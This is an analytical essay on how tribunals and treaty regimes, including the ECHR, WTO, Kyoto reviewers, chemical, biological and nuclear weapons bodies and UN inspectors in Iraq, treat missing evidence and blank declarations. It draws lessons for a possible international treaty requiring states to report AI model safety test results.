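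The European Court of Human Rights developed its approach mainly in cases about killings and disappearances in south-east Turkey and Chechnya. The family must first present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to support the claim if nobody answers it. If missing official documents then prevent the Court from settling the facts, the government must show why the documents couldn't support the family's account, or explain convincingly what happened. A government that does neither is likely to lose. The standard is still proof beyond reasonable doubt, but strong inferences and unrebutted presumptions can satisfy it.

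The Court has applied similar reasoning between states. Georgia complained that Russia had ordered mass expulsions of Georgians in 2006, and Russia refused to produce the official circulars said to contain the orders, because they were state secrets. In *Georgia v. Russia (I)* (2014), the Court held that the refusal breached Russia's duty to cooperate, and found a strong presumption that Georgia's account of the circulars was credible. The Court also had witness statements and reports by international organisations, so here too it did not rely on the refusal alone.

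These judgments can't show how often the threat of an inference leads a state to produce a file, since a state that hands everything over gives the Court no reason to discuss the matter. They do show that a family could win its case through an inference without learning where the missing man was. In *Aslakhanova and Others v. Russia* (2012), after more than a hundred judgments about disappearances in the region, the Court found that Russia's investigations were still ineffective. Similarly, a rival government might obtain a ruling that an AI model counted as dangerous and still not know what the model could do.

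### When a trade authority fills in the blanks

Trade law has the most detailed written rules on what happens when a government or company doesn't answer a request for information. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil claimed that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel asked for details of how one sale was financed, and Canada refused. Canada argued that it had no duty to answer until Brazil had made out a prima facie case, and it considered the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets inadequate.

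The WTO's Appellate Body rejected the idea that a state could wait, holding that members must answer a panel's requests promptly and fully, and that a panel may ask before either side has proved anything. It also held that any panel may draw adverse inferences from a refusal as an ordinary part of finding the facts. Brazil still lost on this point because the panel had chosen not to draw the inference, and the Appellate Body let that choice stand, while remarking that it might well have decided differently. Brazil brought a second case, and in 2002 a new panel found that some of Canada's finance for jet sales was a prohibited subsidy.

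The Canadian case shows that a power is a weak threat when a panel may decline to use it. The rules for import duties are a stronger threat. When a country suspects that foreign companies are selling at unfairly low prices, or with the help of subsidies, its trade authority sends out long questionnaires. If a company or government withholds necessary information, the authority may decide on the "facts available", which can include the allegations of the domestic producers who complained. This procedure is the closest existing parallel to a reporting template backed by a presumption.

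The WTO's anti-dumping agreement limits this power. The authority must specify what information it wants and warn the company what will happen if it doesn't answer. It may not reject imperfect data from a company that did its best, and it must use secondary sources with "special circumspection". Under the agreement, a company that doesn't cooperate may end up worse off than one that does. In *Mexico – Anti-Dumping Measures on Rice* (2005), the Appellate Body held that an authority can't adopt the complainant's figure without checking it against other information it could reasonably use.

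American law is tougher. The Department of Commerce may draw an adverse inference when a company fails to cooperate to the best of its ability, and a federal appeals court held in 2003 that this requires no finding of intent. Since 2015 the department has been able to choose the highest available rate without estimating what the company would have paid if it had answered. Supporters argue that the department can't compel a foreign company to testify, so it needs a penalty severe enough to get companies to answer its questionnaire. Critics respond that the department is punishing the company while presenting the rate as an estimate.

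Adverse inferences can penalise companies for information that their government withholds. For years China refused to give the US Commerce Department full details of a state bank programme that lends to foreign buyers of Chinese goods. Commerce presumed that Chinese exporters had benefited, and in many cases added 10.54% to their duties. Some exporters produced declarations from their American customers saying they had never taken such a loan. Judges at the US Court of International Trade repeatedly sent these decisions back because Commerce had not adequately explained why it needed the missing details to check the declarations. In the meantime, the companies bore the cost of the added duties. An AI treaty could easily penalise a developer in the same way if it wanted to publish its results but its government forbade it.

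### Who judges the silence, and who may see the secret

The forums differ in how much a party must prove before silence counts, and in what the silent party can do about it.

| Forum | Who decides | What must come first | How the silent party can answer | How it handles secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US courts, Rule 37(e) | Judge, sometimes a jury | Duty to preserve, irreplaceable loss, intent to deprive | Dispute the intent, or what the lost records would have shown | Orders limiting who may read the files |
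| EU Product Liability Directive | National court | Plausible claim, then failure to disclose | Rebut the presumed defect | Court measures to protect trade secrets |
| International Court of Justice | The Court's judges | Exclusive control, plus facts that point the same way | Give an explanation or other evidence | No fixed rule; no inference from naval secrecy in 1949 |
| WTO panel | Usually three panelists | A request and a refusal, weighed with the whole record | Offer other evidence | Special procedures for business secrets |
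| "Facts available" | The importing country's authority | Clear request, warning and missing answer | Explain, or supply usable partial data; go to court | Confidential filing with a public summary |
| European Court of Human Rights | The Court's judges | Usually a prima facie case, then missing documents | Show why the documents wouldn't help, or explain events | Restricted access; the state must justify secrecy |

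In every row but one, whoever decides what the missing evidence means is formally independent of both sides. The exception is "facts available", where an agency of the importing government judges foreign parties on a complaint from its own industry. This system also produces the harshest results. Two rival governments that interpreted each other's blank forms would be in the agency's position, but with no court to review their decisions. Treaty bodies have also applied presumptions outside court, as UN inspectors did to gaps in Iraq's accounts of its weapons.

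Courts also differ over how far to trust a government that pleads secrecy. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who had died in the crash of an American bomber asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the secrecy claim without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified the report decades later, the families found much about poor maintenance and little about the equipment. They sued again, this time alleging fraud, and lost because the judges thought the report might have been useful to an enemy at the time.

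The European Court of Human Rights demands more from states that withhold evidence on security grounds. In *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), relatives of Polish officers murdered by the Soviet secret police in 1940 complained about the Russian investigation, and Russia refused to give the Court its decision to close the case. The Court held that a state invoking national security needs reasonable grounds for the secrecy, and should consider redacting the sensitive passages or providing a summary. It found that Russia had broken its duty to cooperate, even though the killings were too old for the Court to rule on the investigation itself. States do have legitimate secrets, and test results on biological weapons are more likely to qualify than most evidence, but a tribunal that accepts every such claim makes it easy for states to hide their worst results.

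One part of the WTO's subsidies agreement is meant to address unreasonable requests for information as well as unreasonable refusals. In some disputes, a neutral facilitator oversees the gathering of information. If a party fails to cooperate, the panel "should draw adverse inferences" after considering the facilitator's advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard each side tried to comply. This process works only if it is started. When Europe complained about American subsidies to Boeing, the United States opposed starting it, and the panel had to decide the case without it.

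## How existing treaties handle forms, blanks and late reports

Many treaties require governments to fill in a form every year, even if no one has accused them of anything. The forms differ in the information they require, whether they distinguish a blank from a nil return, who checks the answers, and what happens when a government leaves something out. The nearest working model of an adverse presumption between states is the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997. It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of nearly forty industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. If one of them left a source of emissions out of its accounts, international reviewers could fill in a figure themselves, and the rules required them to choose a high one.

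### How Kyoto's reviewers filled in missing figures

Each April, a country submitted an inventory of its emissions from two years before, with a row for every source and a report explaining its methods. A team of experts from other countries then reviewed it. The UN climate convention's *Good practice guidance and adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (UNFCCC, 2005) set out when these experts could replace a country's figure with their own. They could make this "adjustment" if data were missing, if the country had departed from the agreed methods, or if it had explained its methods too poorly for anyone to check them.

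The country had several chances to avoid this. The reviewers had to list the problems within 25 weeks of the filing deadline, and the country then had six weeks to answer or send better figures. If problems remained, the reviewers had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment, and the country had another four to accept or reject it. Disagreements went to the protocol's Compliance Committee.

The reviewers normally began with the simplest standard method, which multiplies a measure of activity, such as tonnes of fuel burned, by a standard emission rate. If they lacked the data, they could extend the country's earlier figures or use an average from similar countries. They were to use data provided by the country or published by international bodies, without searching at length. They then multiplied the result by a "conservativeness factor", which was larger for more uncertain sources. For power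 stations, the factor was 1.06 for carbon dioxide and 1.37 for nitrous oxide. For the fluorinated gases in products such as foam and fire extinguishers, it was 1.21, so an estimate of 100 tonnes went into the accounts as 121.

These factors put the figure at the 75th percentile of the plausible range, so there was roughly a one-in-four chance that the true figure was higher. For the base year, usually 1990, the factors ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 and lowered the figure instead. Each country's limit was a percentage of its base-year emissions, so a country gained by overstating those and understating later ones.

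Kyoto therefore presumed a bad figure but not the worst one. If safety scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores worse, the same approach would assign a 75 to a state that reported nothing. A state with an 85 would still gain by hiding it. States would also have less reason to test than if silence counted as 100. An untested state that tested in secret and reported only a score better than the presumed one would lower its score by 28 points on average, instead of 50. But presuming 75 would overstate the risk of an average untested model by 25 points, while presuming 100 would overstate it by 50.

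The rules closed some of the gaps this leniency left. An adjustment could never give a country a better figure than the one it had submitted, and reviewers could depart from the standard factors if the result looked too low. A country could also lose its right to trade emission allowances if its adjustments were large or repeated, for instance if they raised its total by more than 7% in a single year. It could replace an adjustment with a proper estimate until it filed its inventory for 2012, but a base-year adjustment became permanent once the country's emissions limit was fixed.

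### Slovakia's missing gases

A dispute with Slovakia illustrates the procedure. UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012) records that reviewers who visited the country in August 2011 recommended 14 adjustments to its emissions figures for 2008 and 2009. Nine concerned road transport, because Slovakia had not explained the values it used in a computer model of vehicle emissions. The other five concerned fluorinated gases from foam, solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers. Slovakia had reported that these emissions did not occur, but the reviewers thought some of them probably did, since most developed countries had them, as did neighbours with similar economies.

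The 14 adjustments raised the estimate of Slovakia's 2008 emissions by 0.8%, from 48.20 to 48.59 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Slovakia objected, and the committee's enforcement branch held a hearing in Bonn in July 2012. After Slovakia explained its road transport figures, the experts advising the branch agreed that the nine adjustments to them were unnecessary, and the branch dropped them. Slovakia accepted the other five. The experts remarked that the amounts were insignificant and that Slovakia could have avoided the dispute by answering the reviewers' questions properly.

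So nine of the 14 presumptions concerned figures that turned out to be acceptable. The chance to explain prevented a lasting mistake, but the figures for 2008 and 2009 were not settled until July 2012. A developer might release several new AI models in that time.

Slovakia then revised its estimates for the fluorinated gases in its next inventory, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Slovakia* (2013). After more questions from reviewers, it raised its 2008 figure for hydrofluorocarbons, the main group of these gases, by another 23%, and no adjustment was needed. By then, Slovakia's total for 2008 was 50.12 million tonnes, 4% more than it had originally reported. All its fluorinated gases together came to only 0.39 million tonnes, so at least four-fifths of the increase must have come from other sources, and the five adjustments had covered only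 a small part of it.

The enforcement branch also found fault with the way Slovakia compiled its inventory. InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, records that in August 2012 the branch gave the country three months to address the problem but let it keep its trading rights. Slovakia sent a plan in September, and reviewers who visited in October found it had already carried out most of the measures.

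### How often reviewers used adjustments

Adjustments under Kyoto were uncommon, though a reliable total is hard to find. Countries usually sent better figures during the six weeks they had to respond, as Slovakia did in its next review. The threat of an adjustment may therefore have achieved more than the adjustments themselves, although some countries would surely have corrected their figures anyway.

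Formal compliance cases were also few. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, listed Bulgaria, Croatia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine in its summary of one busy year. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2020) added Monaco and Kazakhstan. Most of the earlier cases concerned how a country compiled its inventory, and the penalty in these cases could be serious. Greece lost its right to trade allowances in April 2008, and Bulgaria in June 2010. Each regained it within about eight months, after improving its system. These two cases are stronger evidence than Slovakia's that a penalty can get a government to repair its reporting, because the governments had something to lose.

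*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, a discussion paper, estimated that the reviews took about 4,000 working days a year for some 40 countries, with each review taking roughly 150 days when a team visited the country. The estimates came from a survey that only 46 of about 200 people answered. The paper also compared successive estimates of each country's emissions for the same year. Most changes were smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, and decreases were about as common as increases. The paper proposed cheaper reviews with less attention to small problems.

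The reviews may still have been useful. The comparison begins with the inventories submitted in 2007, when most countries already had working systems, which they may have built because they knew their inventories would be reviewed. It also uses totals for large sectors, which a missing row for fire extinguishers would barely change.

### Codes for leaving out a number

Kyoto inventories were not supposed to contain blanks. A country with no number to report had to enter a code, called a notation key, giving the reason. "NO" meant that the activity did not occur in the country, "NE" that nobody had estimated the emissions, and "C" that the figure was confidential, usually because it would reveal a company's secrets. Two more codes covered activities that don't produce the gas and emissions already counted in another row.

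In an AI template, "NE" would mark a test that nobody ran, and "C" would mark a result that a state was withholding. No code covered lost records, so an AI template would need to add one. Otherwise, a state that had lost the proof of a good result would have to choose a code that didn't fit.

The codes also had different consequences. An "NE" (not estimated) could lead to an adjustment if an agreed method for estimating the emissions existed, but reviewers tolerated some omissions. IISD (2011) reported that reviewers found Slovenia's inventory generally in line with the guidelines even though it had marked some such categories "NE". Rules agreed in 2013 allow "NE" for sources of up to 0.05% of a country's total emissions. Reviewers could ask to see data marked "C" (confidential) but had to keep it secret.

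"NO" is a nil return. It is the strongest claim of the three, but it can also be the most convenient, because it makes the row look complete, while "NE" marks a gap. Slovakia had entered "NO" for emissions from composting industrial waste between 1990 and 2001. It agreed with reviewers that "NE" was the right code, but the UNFCCC review of its next inventory noted that it had entered "NO" again. This was probably carelessness, but it shows that a nil return can hide the fact that nobody made an estimate.

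The rules were stricter about forests and farmland. A country could leave a store of carbon, such as dead wood or soil, out of its accounts only if it showed that the store was not a source of emissions. This puts the burden of proof on the country that leaves something out, but the UNFCCC guidance applied it only to certain land uses.

### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each state to declare within 30 days of joining whether it has chemical weapons. A state that has them must say what they are and where it keeps them, and a state that has none must file a nil return saying so. A government that wants to hide a stockpile therefore has to make a false written declaration. States must also declare each year certain information about factories that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons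 (OPCW) can inspect declared sites, and a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared one, though none ever has.

Late filing by a powerful member had few consequences. The United States filed its first industrial declarations in 2000, about three years late, because it was slow to adopt the necessary laws and regulations. Other governments complained because inspectors were meanwhile visiting their factories and not American ones, but the United States faced no formal penalty.

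Syria's declaration was a much more serious problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW specialists found many gaps in the declaration, partly because samples contained traces of agents that Syria had not mentioned. The government amended it more than fifteen times without resolving the main questions. In 2021, after investigators had found that the country's air force had used chemical weapons, the members suspended Syria's vote and demanded a complete declaration. The government still didn't provide one. An honest declaration would have harmed President Assad far more than losing the vote did. Real cooperation began only after he fell in December 2024.

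### Biological weapons forms

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, and reports are now due by 15 April. The forms cover six areas, including high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. A state can tick a box for "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", so a nil return takes very little effort, but a state that sends nothing faces no penalty.

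Participation has risen slowly. About 40 or 50 states filed in a typical year of the 1990s, and about 70 did around 2010. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) put the record at 113 of 189 members, or 60%. In 2025, 108 had filed by 12 September. A new electronic platform opened in 2024 and may have helped, but the rise began long before that.

Outsiders can learn even less than these figures suggest. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites an official count in which 74 of 113 states let only other members read their reports. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes further weaknesses, including doubts about whether the forms are complete and accurate, and a lack of analysis of what states submit. The support unit that collects the forms has only four posts and no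 mandate to verify them. By comparison, Kyoto's reviews took the equivalent of about 18 people working full time, for a fifth as many countries.

The Soviet Union took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's information exchange from its start in 1987, while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. A high filing rate would not have exposed the programme, because nobody had the authority to check the forms. According to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, some governments think voluntary transparency distracts from the search for formal verification. Others see it as a way to try out ideas that might later become part of verification.

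### Nuclear declarations and the search for what is missing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does more than any of these bodies to check whether a declaration is complete. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, in a single operation. Samples from the site suggested several operations over a longer period. This finding and Iraq's secret nuclear programme led the agency's members to agree a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which more than 140 states have brought into force.

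A state with an Additional Protocol must describe its nuclear sites building by building and report its uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when no nuclear material is involved. It updates most of this every May. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines ask states to write "nothing to declare" under any heading that doesn't apply, so that inspectors can distinguish having nothing to report from an oversight. If something looks wrong, the agency can ask for an explanation and visit the place, usually with 24 hours' notice.

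Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes the success of IAEA verification to cross-checking. Analysts compare a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and with other sources, including news reports, scientific papers and information from other states. Facilities must also provide an itemised list of all their nuclear material, which the agency checks against its own measurements. A missing kilogram of plutonium therefore shows up in the accounts, unlike an omitted AI test. Krawec considers a similar inventory of data-centre hardware for AI, but thinks it is hardly feasible at present because no central body could demand it.

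When a state's declaration has gaps, the IAEA withholds its best assessment rather than presuming that the state has a bomb. That assessment is that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. A little over half the states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol receive it in a given year, and the agency can then carry out fewer routine inspections there. A state therefore has to provide enough information to earn the assessment, and the agency doesn't have to declare anything about the state that might be false.

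But joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in 2021, during a dispute over American sanctions. The agency then lost access to much of the information it needed, though its inspectors remained in the country under Iran's main safeguards agreement.

### Late notices at the World Trade Organization

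The WTO requires its members to report their subsidies, which they normally do every two years. A member that thinks it has none to report must tell the WTO so in writing. Under the subsidies agreement, reporting a subsidy doesn't prejudge whether it is legal. This should make honest reporting easier, but a member that reports a subsidy still gives its rivals information they could use to find grounds for a complaint.

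The share of WTO members that failed to submit the required notice rose from about a quarter in 1995 to more than half by the mid-2010s. The secretariat can send reminders and other members can ask questions, but nobody can fine a government for being late.

If a government doesn't report a subsidy, however, a rival can report it. By 2011, ten years after joining the WTO, China had submitted only one subsidy notice. That October, the United States sent the WTO a list of nearly 200 Chinese programmes, compiled largely from public documents, and China filed its second notice soon afterwards. The timing suggests that the list had some effect, but China may already have been preparing the notice.

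The United States proposed penalties for late filers in 2017, and the European Union, Japan and several others later joined the proposal. Under a 2018 version, a member more than a year late could not have chaired WTO bodies and would have paid a surcharge on its budget contribution. After two years it would have become an "inactive member", allowed to speak in formal meetings only after everyone else. Developing countries could have avoided these penalties by explaining what help they needed.

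India, South Africa and several African countries objected that governments often miss reporting deadlines because they lack staff, and that penalties would fall mainly on poorer countries. Supporters answered that some of the largest subsidisers also reported late or incompletely. Both arguments had merit. Later drafts softened the penalties, but the proposal never won the consensus that the WTO requires for such decisions.

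### Do consequences get forms filled in?

| System | What the form requires | Nil return | Who checks | What follows an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Yearly emissions by gas and source | "Not occurring", separate from "not estimated" and "confidential" | Foreign expert teams | A high substitute figure; possible loss of trading rights |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons on joining; industry every year | Must say whether it has weapons | OPCW inspectors | Questions and inspections; loss of vote for Syria |
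| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly report on laboratories, outbreaks and other activities | "Nothing to declare" box | No official body | No penalty |
| Additional Protocol | Nuclear sites, research, mines and exports | "Nothing to declare" under each heading | IAEA | Questions and visits; no favourable overall finding |
| WTO subsidies agreement | Subsidies, normally every two years | Written statement that there are none | Other members | Questions; a rival may report the subsidy |

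Countries file forms that carry consequences more often, but administrative capacity and other legal duties may explain some of the gap. Nearly all the countries with Kyoto limits filed every year, while at best 60% of members file the biological weapons forms, and the rate for WTO subsidy notices has often been lower. Kyoto's limits applied only to industrialised countries, which mostly had good statistical offices, and EU law separately required many of them to report their emissions. The WTO and the Biological Weapons Convention have many members that struggle to staff a ministry.

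The climate convention itself provides a better comparison. The United States and Turkey had no Kyoto limits, so reviewers could not adjust their figures, but both submitted yearly inventories on much the same forms. *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* shows that these two countries and Canada, which left the protocol, accounted for between a third and two-fifths of the emissions that industrialised countries reported. Rich countries will fill in long forms without the threat of an adjustment, at least when the answers have little consequence for them.

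In April 2025 the United States missed the deadline for its greenhouse-gas inventory under the climate convention for the first time. The convention had no penalty for this. The Environmental Protection Agency had already prepared the report, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained it through a request under domestic freedom-of-information law.

Whether a government reports honestly probably depends at least as much on what it would lose by answering as on the penalty. Slovakia could correct its entry for fire extinguishers and lose almost nothing, while Assad could not fill in his form honestly without admitting to a secret weapons programme. Reporting AI test results would fall between these two cases, and the worst results might be closer to Assad's. The countries that most need to report are free to stay out of a treaty, so a high filing rate among members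 may partly reflect who joined.

Kyoto's method also depended on outsiders being able to estimate what a country had left out. They could use fuel sales, livestock numbers or the emissions of a similar neighbour. Outsiders can also measure some gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, were rising although governments reported almost no production. Scientists later used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

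Outsiders generally can't estimate an AI model's test results in this way. A rival government can run some tests itself if a company sells access to the model, but if a state keeps the model to itself, reviewers could at most use results from models of similar size, as Kyoto's reviewers used figures from neighbouring countries. But two models of the same size can differ greatly in training and safeguards, and one may help a user make a pathogen where the other refuses. The estimate would therefore be much less reliable than the one for Slovakia's fire extinguishers, and the state could disprove it only by revealing the result it was withholding.

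## Iraq, 1991 to 2003, and the presumption that gaps hid weapons

Iraq in the 1990s could not settle its dispute by sending better figures, as Slovakia could with its missing emissions. UN inspectors treated gaps in Iraq's weapons accounts as possible hidden weapons, an embargo continued while the gaps remained, and the United States and Britain cited the gaps when they invaded in 2003. This is the closest case to an adverse presumption between states that deeply distrusted one another. The invaders then searched the country, so we also know roughly how accurate the presumption was.

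### The duty to declare and the destruction of 1991

In April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of the inspections, Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of all these weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declaration and supervise the destruction, and the IAEA would handle the nuclear part. The embargo on Iraqi oil would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

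Iraq's first declaration listed some chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq also told the inspectors that it had no biological or nuclear weapons programme, but it had both.

In the summer of 1991, Iraq destroyed much of its arsenal without any inspectors present. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, gives Iraq's later account. Iraq said that in early July Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of its military industry, ordered the destruction of filled bombs and warheads, bulk chemical and biological agents, missiles and launchers. It said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM", and that it had also destroyed most of the relevant documents.

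The inspectors therefore had to work out what Iraq had once possessed and what had become of it. They used a method called a material balance, adding up what Iraq had made or imported, then subtracting what it had used and what someone could prove it had destroyed. They described anything left over as "unaccounted for".

This worked well for imported missiles, which were large and few. UNSCOM was satisfied that it could account for 817 of the 819 Scuds Iraq had bought. The approach worked badly for anything Iraq had melted, burned or poured away. Iraq had destroyed its home-made engine parts so thoroughly that inspectors could not count them, and UNMOVIC took the lack of evidence as a reason to ask whether Iraq had destroyed them all.

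### A balance for anthrax

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax, nearly all of it at the Al Hakam plant in 1990. It said it had put some into 50 bombs and five missile warheads and had destroyed the remaining bulk stock, about 3,400 litres, at Al Hakam in July and August 1991.

UNSCOM checked the production figure against two estimates of what Iraq could have made. Iraq's fermenters could have produced between 22,000 and 39,000 litres, and the growth medium it couldn't account for was enough for 15,000 to 25,000. UNMOVIC later relied on what it called credible information that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more biological agent at the time of the Gulf War than it declared. UNMOVIC didn't give the source, but thought the extra was most likely all anthrax. Two plants could have made that much in the first two weeks of January 1991 using about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and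 Iraq said that 167 kilograms of the extract had been lost or stolen.

UNSCOM had found live anthrax in samples from the disposal site, but the samples couldn't show how much Iraq had dumped there. UNMOVIC also believed that Iraq had moved its bulk agent away from Al Hakam before the war and was unlikely to have brought it back in July, when inspectors might arrive at any time.

| Anthrax, in litres | Iraq's account | UNMOVIC's estimate |
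|---|---|---|
| Produced | 8,445 | about 15,400 (the declared amount plus 7,000) |
| Left in bulk after filling weapons | about 3,400 | about 10,000 |
| Bulk agent destroyed at Al Hakam in 1991 | all of it | probably none |
| Possibly still in existence | 0 | about 10,000 |

UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which "may still exist". Each step in the reasoning was sensible, but nobody had seen any of the anthrax since 1991, so the last step depended on Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed it.

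### Why the inspectors were suspicious

Iraq had given cause for this suspicion by hiding its biological weapons programme for four years. It converted its Al Hakam plant to civilian production to disguise the plant's earlier use. Inspectors kept investigating through intelligence, information from foreign suppliers, interviews and searches for documents. By early 1995 UNSCOM had what UNMOVIC later called overwhelming evidence of the programme. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but still denied putting them into weapons.

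In August 1995 Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm, including research papers, plans and videotapes. Iraq then made new declarations, acknowledging that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

Supporters of a tough rule can fairly point to these admissions, since a government that had lied for years eventually disclosed a great deal. But the burden of proof had been on Iraq since 1991 and the embargo had been in force throughout, so neither was enough by itself. Iraq made admissions when inspectors already had most of the evidence, and again when it had reason to fear that a defector would supply the rest.

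### Resolution 1441 and the declaration of December 2002

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq 30 days to make a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. Under the text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, false statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to comply and cooperate fully, would be a further material breach. A material breach is a violation serious enough that other parties may suspend their side of an agreement, in this case the ceasefire.

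The word "and" could be read in two ways. On one reading, Iraq would be in further breach only if it both left something out and failed to cooperate, so an incomplete declaration would not be enough. The US Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) took the other view, that omissions would be a breach "by themselves". A United Nations press release on the vote had summarised the paragraph in the same way. Either way, the resolution sent any breach "for assessment" to the Security Council, whose members had not agreed what should happen next.

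The Justice Department's opinion is dated 7 December 2002, the day Iraq submitted its declaration. The declaration and its supporting documents ran to more than 12,000 pages, but UNMOVIC (2003) reported that its experts had found little significant new information about banned weapons in them. In a briefing reproduced by the website Al-Bab, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said that Iraq, with its highly developed administration, should be able to find more records. He also wanted Iraq to provide either the unaccounted-for items, "if they exist", or credible accounts of them.

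By March 2003 UNMOVIC had sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups. One concerned about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, which could still be dangerous after more than 12 years. Another concerned an Iraqi air force document that UNMOVIC had recently received. The document widened the gap in Iraq's accounting because it suggested that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Iraq replied that the document left out three airbases whose records had been destroyed in 1991.

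Iraq also tried to produce physical evidence. In February 2003 it resumed digging at a firing range where it said it had destroyed its biological bombs, and by 3 March it had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and over 250 fragments. UNMOVIC thought the dig was unlikely to settle the matter, because it couldn't verify how many bombs Iraq had made or distinguish between the base plates of two types of bomb.

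The nuclear accounts were in much better order. The IAEA reported no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues as of December 1998, and in early 2003 it had found no plausible sign that Iraq had revived its programme. Iraq had initially lied about this programme too, but inspectors could still check at least some of its later claims. Nuclear material is presumably easier to trace than a bacterium that any competent laboratory can grow.

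### How governments read the gaps

UNMOVIC mostly wrote that it could not exclude a possibility, or that an item might remain, but some governments were less careful. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Saddam had not accounted for enough material to make over 25,000 litres of anthrax. This was the top of the range that UNSCOM had calculated from the growth medium, so Bush was treating an upper estimate of what Iraq could have made as the amount it had to explain.

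The United States and Britain drafted a resolution, published by CBS News, in which the Council would note that Iraq's declaration contained false statements and omissions and that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully. France, Germany and Russia drew a different conclusion from the same gaps. In a February memorandum, they accepted that suspicions remained but wrote that nobody had shown that Iraq still had banned weapons, and they asked for more inspections. The sponsors never put the draft resolution to a vote, and the invasion began on 20 March.

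The Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq without agreeing on how strong the resulting presumption was. France thought it justified further inspection, while the United States used it to help justify a war. An AI treaty could have the same problem if it made an unreported test a breach but left each government to decide the consequence.

### What the search found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led its final phase, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, as Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reported. The group did find a small number of old chemical munitions, according to The Independent, and foreign troops found more in later years. These were left over from before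 1991, and the presumption that gaps hid a usable stockpile was wrong.

The presumption was partly right about the anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had possessed more than it declared. Staff of Rihab Taha, who had led the work, had dumped some of it, chemically deactivated, near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah, in an area surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. They said they never declared this mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime where they had put it. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Taha and other officials spent years denying that the missing anthrax had ever existed. The Survey Group could trace only part of the undeclared amount.

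UNMOVIC had therefore correctly inferred that Iraq was lying about how much anthrax it had made and where it had kept it, but was wrong to presume that the extra anthrax had probably survived. The error is easy to make because a lie about a past weapon looks like evidence that the weapon still exists. The scientists were hiding an embarrassing disposal, and they feared their own government more than the inspectors. Staff at a laboratory under an AI treaty could similarly hide a test, for instance because they had run it without permission.

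### Whether the pressure worked

The pressure on Iraq probably achieved more disarmament than disclosure. Iraq destroyed its weapons within months of Resolution 687, apparently to avoid trouble with the inspectors, but left no trustworthy account of the destruction. If the aim was to get rid of the weapons, the policy succeeded early, although nobody outside Iraq could be sure of it. An AI treaty might similarly lead a state to delete a dangerous model and its test results, which would make its rivals safer but leave them no way of knowing that they were.

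The presumption became less effective over time. In the early 1990s Iraq had a great deal to reveal, and pressure backed by evidence eventually brought much of it out. By 2002 it had few secrets left that would have reassured anyone. Iraq also had reason to doubt that full disclosure would get it better treatment, because in 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

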